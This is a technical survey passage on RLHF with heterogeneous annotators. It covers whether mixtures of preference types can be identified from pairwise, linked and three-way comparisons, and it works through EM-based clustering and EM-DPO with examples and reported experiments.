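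*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the ambiguity changes who agrees with whom. In one population, half of the annotators like two responses equally and the other half dislike both equally. In another population, half like the first response and dislike the second, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone values all remaining responses at zero. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so unlinked comparisons cannot show whether the two responses appeal to the same annotators or to different ones.

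A related ambiguity exists when the shares are unequal. If 60% of annotators have reward r and 40% pick at random, a wins with probability 0.6σ(D) + 0.2. If 80% have reward r and 20% have reward −r, the probability is 0.8σ(D) + 0.2(1 − σ(D)), which is the same. So a large group of careless annotators is indistinguishable from a smaller group with the opposite preferences. This is a problem if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some ratings express no preference.

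These two populations have the same average reward, 0.6r, so a developer who only wants the average doesn't need to tell them apart. But protecting the worst-off group requires knowing whether the opposing minority exists.

### What linked comparisons reveal

Two comparisons by the same annotator remove much of this ambiguity. Take the equal mixture of r and −r again, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in r between the first and second response in each comparison. Write t = 2σ(D) − 1, which is positive if r favours the first response and negative if it favours the second. The probability that an annotator picks the first response both times is

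½σ(D₁)σ(D₂) + ½σ(−D₁)σ(−D₂) = ¼(1 + t₁t₂).

If the answers were unrelated, this probability would be ¼. Its difference from ¼ determines the product t₁t₂. When both comparisons are of the same pair, the product is t², which gives the size of the reward difference but not its sign. For example, annotators with a reward difference of 2 in either direction repeat their choice 79% of the time. When the pairs differ, the sign of the product shows whether r is higher for the first response in both pairs or in only one.

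These products determine r up to its sign. The sign only affects how the two types are labelled, because swapping r and −r leaves an evenly split population unchanged. Questions don't need to be repeated, because t₁² can be computed from three different pairs as (t₁t₂)(t₁t₃)/(t₂t₃), provided that t₁, t₂ and t₃ are all nonzero.

This calculation assumes that the types are equally large and have opposite rewards. Without these assumptions, recovering two types from a single pair of responses takes three picks per annotator. In the running example, 60% of annotators pick A with probability 0.881 and 40% with probability 0.018. One pick per annotator determines only the mean of these probabilities, 0.536. A second pick also determines their variance across annotators, 0.179, and a third determines their skewness. The skewness depends only on the shares of the two types, so it gives the 60/40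 split. Given the split, the variance determines how far apart the two probabilities are, and the mean then determines their values. This method requires an annotator's repeated picks to be independent given the reward, which fails if people remember their earlier answers.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Now suppose each annotator makes just one comparison, and that the comparisons cover all pairs of n responses to one prompt. Unlimited data then give n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. With K types, each type has n − 1 unknown rewards and the population has K − 1 free shares, which makes

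K(n − 1) + K − 1 = Kn − 1 unknowns.

If there are fewer equations than unknowns, the solutions generally come in continuous families. Two types and four responses give 6 equations and 7 unknowns, so at least five responses are necessary. Recovering K types requires at least 2K + 1 responses when K is 2 or more.

| Number of types | Fewest responses that pass the count | Pairwise probabilities | Unknowns |
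|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 35 |

The earlier mixture with rewards (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) has only three responses, too few to meet the counting condition. A different population, half with rewards (3.54, 3, 0) and half with (1.09, 0, 3), produces the same three pooled probabilities to within 0.1 percentage points. The average reward of A is higher than that of B by 1 point in the first population and by 0.82 points in the second. One type in the first population is indifferent between A and B, whereas both types in the second prefer A.

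Having at least as many equations as unknowns is necessary for recovering the types, but not sufficient. With 100 responses and two types, there are 4,950 equations and only 199 unknowns. But if the types are equally large and have opposite rewards, each response in a pair is preferred with probability ½, so any reward function r, paired with −r, solves every equation.

A mixture of annotator types can be detected even from unlinked comparisons because it can produce probabilities that no single Bradley–Terry model fits. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a single model uses only n − 1 parameters to describe all n(n − 1)/2 comparison probabilities among n items. The probabilities can therefore deviate from the model in many ways, and different mixtures usually cause different deviations. Even so, Fang and colleagues call these mixtures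 "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Two types and five responses

Zhang and colleagues prove that five responses are generically enough for two types, even when the shares are unknown. They call the model Bradley–Terry–Luce and work with scores, which are exponentials of rewards. If type 1 gives response i the score a_i, type 2 gives it b_i, and type 1 has share p, then i beats j with probability

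p a_i/(a_i + a_j) + (1 − p) b_i/(b_i + b_j).

Multiplying by the denominators turns each of these equations into a polynomial equation in the scores and p. By the theorem, if n ≥ 5, the system has exactly two solutions, even over the complex numbers, for all true parameter values outside a set of measure zero. These solutions are the true parameters and the same parameters with the types relabelled.

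The proof relies on a principle from algebraic geometry. If one system in a family of polynomial systems has exactly two solutions, counted with multiplicity, then almost every system in the family has at most two. Here, almost every system has at least two, since the true parameters and their relabelling are both solutions, so it is enough to find one system with exactly two. Zhang and colleagues used scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with p = 0.3, and used the algebra program Magma to confirm that there were no other solutions.

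The principle can fail because solutions can go to infinity. For example, the equation x(1 − tx) = 0 has the solutions 0 and 1/t, but only 0 when t = 0. Testing it at t = 0 would suggest that such equations usually have one solution, when nearly all have two. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote their system as a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of polynomials that is easier to analyse. Solutions can go to infinity only where a coefficient in this basis is zero, and they checked that none is zero in their test case.

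Extending the result to more than five responses is simpler. Once the scores of the first five and the value of p are known, comparing them with a sixth response gives five equations for its two unknown scores. These equations are linear in the two scores and their product, so they almost always have a single solution. The same step works for each additional response.

If the shares are known, there are only 2n − 2 unknowns, so with four responses there are as many equations as unknowns, six of each. But such a system can still have several separate solutions, just as x² = 4 does. Zhang and colleagues prove generic identifiability for known shares of 70% and 30% with at least five responses, and say the same procedure can check other shares.

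#### The exceptional populations

One exception is the homogeneous population that ordinary RLHF assumes. If both types have the same reward, p has no effect on the data, so no method can recover it. Any population in which one type picks at random or the two types have opposite rewards is also an exception, by the same argument as for careless annotators.

The proof for unknown shares also excludes p = ½, where the two types are equally large. Such populations have measure zero among all two-type populations, so the theorem does not establish whether they are usually identifiable. Its exceptions are negligible only if real populations do not tend towards them. This seems doubtful for political questions, where two camps of similar size may hold nearly opposite views.

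Outside the exceptional set, a developer could recover the average reward from unlinked comparisons by first recovering the types. Shirali and colleagues prove that recovering the average reward from such comparisons is impossible in general, but their result allows more than two types, while Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes only two. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of three or more types, and whether the parameters can be found with a reasonable amount of data and computing time.

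The theorem doesn't apply directly to most RLHF data either, because it requires the probabilities for all ten pairs among five responses to the same prompt. If a dataset has two responses per prompt and rewards can vary freely between prompts, each new prompt adds one known probability but two unknown reward differences, so adding prompts makes the shortage of equations worse.

### Choices among three responses

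Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences, regardless of dataset size". This does not contradict the theorem for two types. Both results concern one comparison per annotator, but they make different assumptions about the population.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a linear reward, θ·φ(x,y), and let the weight vector θ follow any distribution across annotators. They ask whether comparisons always determine this distribution, and the equal mixture of θ and −θ is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types and ignore a set of measure zero that contains this counterexample, so the two results are compatible. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned mechanisms for collective decisions, says more cautiously that pairwise comparisons "can be insufficient"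 without further structure.

The stronger wording is justified if tastes vary continuously. Suppose the weights have a bell-shaped distribution, so that every region of possible weights contains some annotators. We can then move equal small amounts of probability from around θ and −θ to around two other opposite vectors. Annotators with opposite vectors, in equal amounts, always split evenly on a comparison, so no comparison probability changes. Other distributions therefore always fit the comparisons from such a population equally well.

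Asking each annotator to choose the best of three responses removes this cancellation. Under the multinomial logit model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry, an annotator chooses each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In the earlier example, two equal parties have rewards (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1) for A, B and C. The first party chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186, and the second party has the probabilities for A and C swapped. On average, A and C are each chosen 34.6% of the time, and B, the compromise, is chosen least often, at 30.7%. If the rewards were (½, 1, 0) and (½, 0, 1), A would be the one chosen 30.7% of the time. Three-way choices can therefore distinguish these two populations, which pairwise comparisons cannot do.

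For the general result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. As they restate it, a single choice from each of infinitely many annotators identifies the distribution of θ if four conditions hold:

- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The responses' feature vectors vary over an open region that includes zero.
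- An annotator's weights are independent of the features of the responses shown.
- The moments of the distribution do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition), which holds for the normal distribution, for instance.

Comparisons among three responses reveal more about the distribution of θ across annotators than comparisons between two. Suppose one response has a small feature vector z and the others have zero features. Each derivative of its choice probability with respect to z, taken at zero, is a constant times a moment of θ·z across annotators. With two responses, the constants for all even moments are zero because the logistic curve is symmetric around its midpoint, so the data reveal the mean but not the variance. With three responses, the choice probability at zero is 1/3 instead of 1/2, and none of the constants is zero. The data then reveal every moment, and the Carleman condition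 ensures that the moments determine the distribution.

#### An experiment with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators who chose the phrase that best matched their personality. The phrases came from a set of 990, each scored on one of five personality traits. Thirty percent of the annotators had trait weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), 30% had the opposite weights, and 40% had weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Each annotator chose once, from either two or three phrases. To find the types, they used EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a policy for each type. The table shows the accuracy of the best resulting policy for each group.

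| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The results for choices between two phrases match the theory's predictions. The two opposite personalities cancel out, so the data look as if 40% of annotators had the third personality and 60% picked at random. Accuracy is therefore well above chance only for the third group.

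Three-way choices raise accuracy for the opposite groups by 6.9 and 3.4 points, but it remains about 18 points below training with known types. Some of the gain may come simply from having more information per choice, since choosing among three phrases reveals more than choosing between two. A simpler method, which sorted annotators by K-means clustering of their responses, improved by only 1.6 and 1.5 points. Testing two groups whose preferences are not opposite would help show how much of the gain comes from the extra information.

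The theorem also assumes that annotators follow the multinomial logit model, which is a stronger assumption than Bradley–Terry on pairs. Fang and colleagues explain that the model rests on Luce's choice axiom, under which adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. Critics consider this too restrictive. Suppose an annotator chooses among answer A and two paraphrases of answer B, all equally good. The model predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time, but an annotator who first decides between A and B would choose A half the time.

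In the two-party example, the evidence of disagreement was that one response won 30.7% of choices instead of 33.3%. About 1,300 choices are enough to detect this difference at two standard errors. A modest violation of Luce's axiom could produce the same difference even if the annotators all agreed.

### Rankings and several choices per annotator

Older work on mixtures of ranking models mostly assumes richer data. For example, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett–Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies full rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, an annotator picks the best response by the multinomial logit rule, then the best of the rest, and so on. A full ranking therefore contains several comparisons by the same person.

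K types are provably not strictly identifiable from rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer responses. For two types the bound is tight, so four responses suffice. For generic identifiability, n responses are enough if K ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!. Rankings of eight responses can thus generically identify up to six types, whereas counting equations gives a limit of at most three types for single comparisons.

In *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (2018), Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins consider two equally large types, the case that the theorem for unlinked comparisons leaves out. They show that choices between two responses alone are not enough to recover the parameters, but that a polynomial-time algorithm can recover them if it also has choices among three. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tang extended the identifiability result to unequal shares in 2020. Zhang and colleagues find that three-way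 choices alone are enough to identify two types for almost all parameter values if there are at least four responses. With four responses, each of the four sets of three gives two independent probabilities, so there are eight equations for seven unknowns.

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives a sample size for recovering annotator types. Each annotator makes several comparisons, and the algorithm averages products of two and three picks by the same annotator. These averages contain the same kind of information as the variance and skewness in the running example. The algorithm uses the averages to recover each type's pairwise probabilities, then fits a reward to each type.

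The bound on the number of samples grows as K^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴ for K types and n responses, so doubling the number of responses multiplies it by more than eight. It applies only if the parameters satisfy an incoherence condition, which roughly means that the differences between types are spread over many pairs. K must also be much smaller than n^(2/7), which is about 7 when n is 1,000. Such a bound would be hard to use for language models, because nearly every response in the data is new.

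### How much data near an exception

Identifiability guarantees recovery only with unlimited data, so a population near the exceptional set may be identifiable and still need far more comparisons than anyone could collect.

Two types of annotator compare three responses, A, B and C. One type values them at 2, 1 and 0, and the other has the opposite rewards. If the learner initially knows only that the types have opposite rewards, there are three unknowns (two reward differences and one share) and three pairwise probabilities.

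Let s be the difference between the types' shares, and let q be twice a pair's pooled win probability minus one. For this mixture, q equals s times the value of t for that pair. The Bradley–Terry model requires t_AC = (t_AB + t_BC)/(1 + t_AB t_BC), and substituting q/s for each t gives

s² = q_AB q_BC q_AC / (q_AB + q_BC − q_AC).

Suppose one type of annotator assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other type assigns 0, 1 and 2. If 60% of annotators are the first type and 40% are the second, A beats B 54.6% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 57.6% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function that matched the results for A against B and B against C would predict that A beats C 59.2% of the time. This difference of 1.5 percentage points is the only sign of a second type, and it falls to 0.16 points when the shares are 51% and 49%.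 It is roughly proportional to s, the difference between the two shares, while the sampling error stays about the same, so the number of comparisons needed to detect the second type grows as 1/s² as s shrinks.

The table shows how many comparisons of each pair are needed to estimate the first type's reward difference between A and B, whose true value is 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

| Shares of the two types | Comparisons needed per pair |
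|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 5,800 |
| 60% and 40% | 120,000 |
| 51% and 49% | 12 million |
| 50% and 50% | No number is enough |

Weak preferences cause the same difficulty. If we halve all the rewards in the 60/40 case, the same relative precision takes about 2.8 million comparisons per pair instead of 120,000. The pooled probabilities then reflect little more than the average reward. Strong preferences distort the pooled reward but make the types easier to find.

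If each annotator compares A with B twice and the two answers are linked, the probability of making the same choice both times does not depend on the types' shares, so the required sample size doesn't either. About 720 annotators are enough for the same standard error on the size of the reward difference, even when the types are equally large. In the 60/40 case, their 1,440 comparisons replace 360,000 unlinked ones. Both calculations rely on knowing that the types are opposite.

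### Rewards that are linear in shared features

If rewards are linear in d features shared across prompts, each type has one set of d weights that applies to every prompt. K types then have Kd + K − 1 unknowns in total, and new prompts add equations without adding unknowns. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt can now be informative if the feature differences vary enough.

Suppose A and B in the running example differ by one unit of a single feature, which 60% of annotators value at 2 and 40% at −4. Pairs from other prompts differ in this feature by smaller or larger amounts.

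| Difference in the feature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks for the response with more of it | 49.0% | 48.6% | 53.6% | 58.9% | 60.0% |

A single reward could not produce this pattern, because the same response would win a majority at every difference. When the difference is large, nearly every annotator follows their own preference, so the win rate approaches the 60% share of the first type. The win rate reflects the average weight when the difference is small. A difference of 0.1 is equivalent to dividing all rewards in the earlier case by ten, and it gives an estimate of −0.38 per unit, close to the true average of −0.4.

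This method finds the average for any population, including one with opposite types. With several features, the slope of the win probability at zero difference is a quarter of the average weight vector. The method does not contradict the impossibility result for the average reward, because that result assumes no such linear structure. But it needs many comparisons, about 11,000 to distinguish 49.0% from 50% at two standard errors. It also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model when they compare nearly identical responses, where careless picks are most likely.

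Linearity also removes the limit of two types. If feature differences can vary freely, single comparisons identify any finite number of types, provided that none is indifferent and no two have exactly opposite weight vectors. As the feature difference grows along a direction in which every type has a preference of a different strength, each type's choice probability approaches 0 or 1 exponentially, more slowly for types with weaker preferences. At large differences, the slowest type accounts for most of the gap between the overall choice probability and its limit, so one can determine its contribution, subtract it and repeat for the next type. Opposite types approach their limits at the same speed, so this method cannot separate their contributions. In practice, separating exponential curves in noisy data is very difficult, and the argument does not show how many comparisons are needed.

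All of these results assume that an annotator's type is independent of the prompts and responses they see. Random assignment of prompts would ensure this. In PRISM, however, participants wrote their own prompts, so people with different preferences may have asked about different things. The share of each type would then vary from prompt to prompt, and a learner that assumed fixed shares could mistake this variation for a difference in rewards.

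A developer can also skip the mixture and estimate each annotator's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues note that a person's choice probabilities determine θ uniquely if the feature differences in that person's comparisons span all d dimensions. With the 4,096 features of a model like LLaMA 7B, this takes at least 4,096 different pairs per person, and more comparisons in practice because a single choice does not reveal its probability.

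## Sorting annotators into types and learning a reward for each

A developer who knew each type's reward function could use the linked comparisons to sort annotators into types, and could fit the reward functions if the types were known instead. At the start, the developer knows neither, so clustering methods alternate between sorting annotators and fitting rewards. These methods need identifiable types and enough comparisons from each annotator to determine that person's type.

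### How many comparisons reveal an annotator's type

Suppose the rewards and shares of both types are known, as in the running example, and a new annotator compares A with B several times. By Bayes' rule, each pick of A multiplies the odds that the annotator belongs to the majority by 0.881/0.018, or about 49. Each pick of B divides them by 0.982/0.119, or about 8. The odds start at 60 to 40, so someone who picks each response twice has a 98% probability of belonging to the majority.

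The Bhattacharyya bound limits how often this procedure goes wrong. For each possible sequence of picks, the best classifier errs with the smaller of two probabilities, w₁P₁ and w₂P₂, where w is a type's share and P is the probability of the sequence under that type. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. Summing over all sequences of n independent picks gives

error ≤ √(w₁w₂) ρⁿ, where ρ = √(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

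and p₁ and p₂ are the types' probabilities of picking the first response. In the running example ρ is 0.468, so the error after four comparisons is below 2.4%. The exact figure is 0.45%.

The number of comparisons depends heavily on how strongly the types disagree. The table assumes shares of 60% and 40%.

| Reward difference for each type | ρ | Comparisons that bring the bound below 2% |
|---|---|---|
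| 2 and −4 | 0.468 | 5 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.648 | 8 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.887 | 27 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.970 | 104 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.981 | 172 |

The bound is somewhat loose. For differences of 0.5 and −0.5, a direct calculation gives about 70 comparisons instead of 104. When the opposite preferences are weak, the number of comparisons needed grows as the inverse square of the reward difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

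If annotators compare different pairs, each pair contributes its own factor ρ. Pairs on which the types have the same reward difference contribute a factor of 1, so they don't help sort annotators. If the types in the running example disagreed about only one pair in ten, sorting an annotator with the same accuracy would take about 40 comparisons instead of four. With five comparisons and reward differences of 0.5 and −0.5, the best possible classifier puts 28% of annotators in the wrong type. For comparison, the median PRISM participant had six conversations.

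### Expectation–maximization

When the rewards are also unknown, the usual method is expectation–maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is each annotator's type. The developer chooses the number of types, K, and then follows these steps.

1. Guess a share w_u and a reward r_u for each type u.
2. In the E-step, compute the probability γ_iu that annotator i belongs to type u. It is proportional to w_u times the probability of all of i's picks under r_u, and it sums to one over the types.
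3. In the M-step, set w_u to the average of γ_iu over annotators. Then refit r_u by maximum likelihood to everyone's comparisons, giving those of annotator i the weight γ_iu.
4. Repeat the E-step and M-step until the estimates stop changing.

This version uses soft assignment, which means an annotator can count partly towards several types. The next table shows it applied to the running example, with an unlimited number of annotators who each compare A with B four times. The initial guess is that there are two equally large types, one preferring A by one point and the other preferring B by one point.

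| Round | Share of first type | Its reward difference | Second type's reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 55.7% | 2.07 | −2.29 |
| 2 | 58.2% | 2.12 | −3.23 |
| 3 | 59.5% | 2.04 | −3.74 |
| 4 | 59.8% | 2.01 | −3.93 |
| True values | 60.0% | 2.00 | −4.00 |

Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment in their max-min method. Their E-step assigns each annotator entirely to the type whose reward makes that annotator's choices most probable, without accounting for how common each type is. The M-step then fits each type's reward only to the annotators assigned to that type, so each comparison trains one reward model instead of K.

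Hard assignment loses little accuracy when preferences are strong. In the running example, with four comparisons per annotator, it estimates reward differences of 2.03 and −3.94. But its estimates can be far off when preferences are weak. Suppose two equally large types have reward differences of 0.5 and −0.5, and each annotator compares A with B five times. Hard assignment puts everyone who picked A at least three times into one cluster. Members of that cluster picked A 71% of the time, so the fitted difference is 0.89. The same people would pick A in only 55% of new comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of 0.22.

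This bias arises because the method uses the same picks to sort the annotators and to fit the rewards. Annotators who happen to pick A often end up in the A cluster and make its preference look stronger than it is. Collecting more comparisons per annotator reduces the bias, but adding annotators does not. Soft assignment can avoid it by splitting an uncertain annotator's weight between the clusters. With unlimited annotators, the true differences of 0.5 and −0.5 are a stable solution of soft EM.

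### What EM guarantees

Soft EM never lowers the likelihood of the data. To see why, write P_u(i) for the probability of all of annotator i's picks under reward r_u. Because the logarithm is concave, any weights γ_iu that sum to one for each annotator satisfy

Σ_i log Σ_u w_u P_u(i) ≥ Σ_i Σ_u γ_iu log(w_u P_u(i)/γ_iu).

The left side is the log-likelihood. The E-step chooses the weights that make both sides equal, and the M-step then increases the right side or leaves it unchanged. Since the left side is never smaller than the right, the log-likelihood cannot fall. Hard assignment has a similar guarantee for a different quantity, the total log-likelihood counting each annotator only under their best-fitting type.

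The guarantee for soft EM also holds if the M-step increases the right side without maximizing it. This matters for language models, whose training takes many small gradient steps and rarely reaches an exact maximum. Steps based on random batches of data can occasionally lower the right side, so in practice the likelihood rises only on average.

A rising likelihood does not ensure that EM finds the best solution. If both types in the running example start with a difference of 0.143, the pooled value, every annotator is equally likely to belong to either type. The M-step then learns the same pooled reward for both types, so EM stays at this solution even though it fits the linked comparisons much worse than the true types do.

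*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains a mixture of policies with a variational form of EM. It proves that the gradient of its objective tends to zero under assumptions of smoothness, boundedness and coercivity (roughly, that the parameters cannot diverge to infinity). But the gradient is also zero at the pooled solution above, so the theorem does not imply that the method recovers the types. The method also infers a type from each comparison separately instead of from all of an annotator's comparisons, so it does not use the links between them that help identify the types.

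### A bound for clustered rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, bound the loss of policies trained on clustered rewards. Each of N annotators makes N_p comparisons and may have a reward of their own. All these rewards are linear in k shared features, which the method first learns from everyone's comparisons. It then chooses K weight vectors and a cluster for each annotator to maximize

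Σ_i max_u (log-likelihood of annotator i's comparisons under cluster u's reward).

The method assigns each annotator to exactly one cluster (hard assignment) and finally trains one policy for each cluster. The theorem assumes exact maximization, but the practical version uses EM and DPO.

To measure how much two annotators differ, Park and colleagues use the label discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between the average log-likelihoods of the two people's comparisons. For a single pair of responses, if two people pick A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and no reward difference in the class exceeds H, their label discrepancy is H|p₁ − p₂|. In the running example with H = 4, the label discrepancy between the two types is 3.45.

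Theorem 3.4 compares each person with the pooled data of their cluster. Let D be the average label discrepancy between them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average suboptimality per person is at most

cκ [ (log(2K/δ) + kK log(N_p/k)) / N_p + D² + E ]^(1/4).

Here c is a constant, κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences, and E is the remaining estimation error, mainly from learning the shared features.

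Adding clusters can make each one more uniform, which lowers the bias D² in the bound. But each extra cluster also adds k weights to estimate, which increases the variance term kK log(N_p/k)/N_p. In the running example, D is 1.66 with everyone in one cluster. Splitting the two types correctly reduces it to zero, so a third cluster would only increase the variance.

The error falls as N_p^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person. The same paper proves a rate of N_p^(−1/2) for rewards fitted to each individual, which requires only about four times as many. The rate for clusters is slower because the proof has to cover every way of assigning people to them. It does this with a lemma from work on federated learning by Mansour and coauthors, which bounds the loss in log-likelihood only at the rate N_p^(−1/2). Converting this into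 a bound on reward error takes a square root, which gives N_p^(−1/4).

Recruiting more annotators does not reduce the variance term, which depends on N_p but not N. This fits the example with five comparisons per annotator, where hard assignment stays biased however many annotators take part.

The bound is far too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, κ is about 57. If there are also two clusters and one feature, with δ = 0.05, c = 1 and D = E = 0, the bound drops below 4 points, the largest possible loss, only after about 1.3 million comparisons per person.

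The theorem also bounds only the average loss, so if a type makes up 5% of annotators, its members could lose 20 times the average amount without violating it. D refers to the clusters that the method finds, so the result does not show that these clusters match the true types.

#### Why the proof drops pessimism

Pessimism requires knowing which rewards are plausible for each cluster, and that depends on which annotators belong to it. Park and colleagues point out that one would need a separate confidence set for every possible clustering. With sixty annotators and two non-empty clusters, there are more than 10^17 possible clusterings.

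They therefore let each policy maximize the estimated reward of its cluster. This requires a stronger assumption about the data, that the coverage coefficient is bounded for every policy and every annotator, not just for the best policy, because an estimation error could lead the learner to choose any policy. In the earlier example with only one comparison of B with C, a pessimistic guarantee would depend on the coefficient of 1.0 for A, the best response, but this theorem would depend on the coefficient of about 32 for C.

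### EM-DPO and its compromise policy

EM can also train policies directly. EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, keeps one policy (a language model) per type and computes the probability of each choice from the policies with DPO's formula. The E-step estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. The M-step trains each policy with the DPO loss, weighting each annotator's comparisons by that probability for the policy's type. Like the identifiability results, the method assumes that prompts are independent of annotators' types.

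The published pseudocode starts with K identical copies of the reference policy and equal shares. If it were followed literally, the copies would always stay identical, like the two types that both start at 0.143. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by using K-means clustering for the initial assignments. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may converge to saddle points.

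EM-DPO produces one policy per type, but a developer who cannot tell a user's type needs a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it by min-max regret, minimizing the largest regret of any type plus a KL penalty. The regret of type u is the expected reward of its own optimal policy π_u minus that of the shared policy π, both measured by r_u. Unlike the alignment gap, regret leaves out the KL penalties. As in DPO, the policies imply the rewards, so the method needs no separate reward model. In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the shared policy outputs A with probability 30.6%, which gives both types a regret of 1.15.

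Solving this problem directly is expensive for language models, since each step requires new samples from π and scores from all K policies. The experiments use a lighter procedure. It starts with equal weights on the types and repeats three operations:

- train one policy for a few batches with DPO, weighting each annotator by the weights of the types they probably belong to,
- measure every type's regret,
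- multiply each type's weight by an exponential function of its regret and rescale the weights.

The lighter procedure brings back some of the distortion caused by pooling, because it still fits one Bradley–Terry model to the reweighted comparisons. Suppose two equally large types assign A, B and C rewards of (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, the exact min-max policy outputs B 57.6% of the time. By symmetry, the lighter procedure should keep the types' weights equal. If every pair is equally common, it fits a reward for B only 0.45 points above the others, although B's average reward across the types is 1 point higher. Its policy therefore outputs B 44.0% of the time, and the largest regret is 1.24, compared with 1.11 under the exact policy.

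Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a variant that needs no further training and has provable guarantees for its optimization. It only chooses how often to use each type's existing policy, which reduces the problem to a small zero-sum game. In the example, it would output B only 26.5% of the time, with a regret of 1.42 for both types. Mixing the types' policies can't make a response that is no type's first choice more likely than it already is under at least one of those policies.

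#### Results on simulated survey respondents

Besides the personality experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on subjects such as politics and religion. They simulated annotators from four countries, drawing each annotator's answers from the national distribution. They used 1,500 annotators for training, each with 32 comparisons, and 400 for testing. The table shows the accuracy of the best policy for each country.

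| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| K-means clusters, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| One policy for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

EM-DPO beats the single policy for Britain and Pakistan and loses to it for Indonesia and Mexico. On average it gains about half a percentage point. Even knowing every respondent's country adds only one point, so sorting people could help little on this test. The comparison also favours methods with several policies, because the researchers used the evaluation data to pick the best policy for each country.

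EM-DPO does better on the reward margin, the average amount by which a policy's implied reward favours the chosen answer. Its margin for Pakistan is 1.62, compared with 1.18 when countries are known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. But a policy can also increase its margin by moving further from the reference policy, and the two methods' accuracies are nearly the same.

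The compromise policy reduced the largest regret more clearly. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for a uniform mixture of the EM-DPO policies. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Three of the four groups in the survey data had no regret under the compromise policy. This can happen because regret ignores the KL penalty, so a policy that moves further from the reference policy than a group's own optimal policy does can give that group more reward.

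The method measures regret using the groups and rewards that EM-DPO inferred, so the results depend on how well EM-DPO sorted the annotators. The simulated respondents have known countries and answer distributions, so the method could have been evaluated against the true groups.

### Clustering experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues achieved the cleanest recovery of types in 2024, in an easy case. They ran hard-assignment EM with two clusters on each of the three pairs of GPT-4-simulated groups described earlier. Each pair had 60 training annotators, half from each group. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the correct cluster.

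The perfect result is not surprising, because the groups were the same size and had opposing instructions, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters. If the rewards were known and the groups differed as much as the types in the running example, four comparisons per person would be enough to classify all 60 people correctly more than 75% of the time. The experiment shows that the alternating procedure can find such rewards from scratch, but it gives little evidence of how well the procedure would work with weak preferences or a small minority.

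Park and colleagues tested their method on human judgements of Reddit summaries. They divided the five annotators with the most comparisons into two clusters and used 5,373 training comparisons from each annotator. They fitted the reward models without pessimism, using the language models GPT-J 6B and LLaMA3 8B. For LLaMA3 8B, both the clustered rewards and separate rewards for each person predicted held-out choices better than a pooled reward, a statistically significant difference over three runs (p < 0.006). To get this gain, they had to train part of the language model to learn the shared features, because training only a final layer was not enough.

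This is evidence that real annotators differ in ways a reward model can use. It is weaker evidence for clustering, because with thousands of comparisons from each of the five people, there is little need to group them and learn a shared reward. A typical dataset has far more annotators and far fewer comparisons from each.

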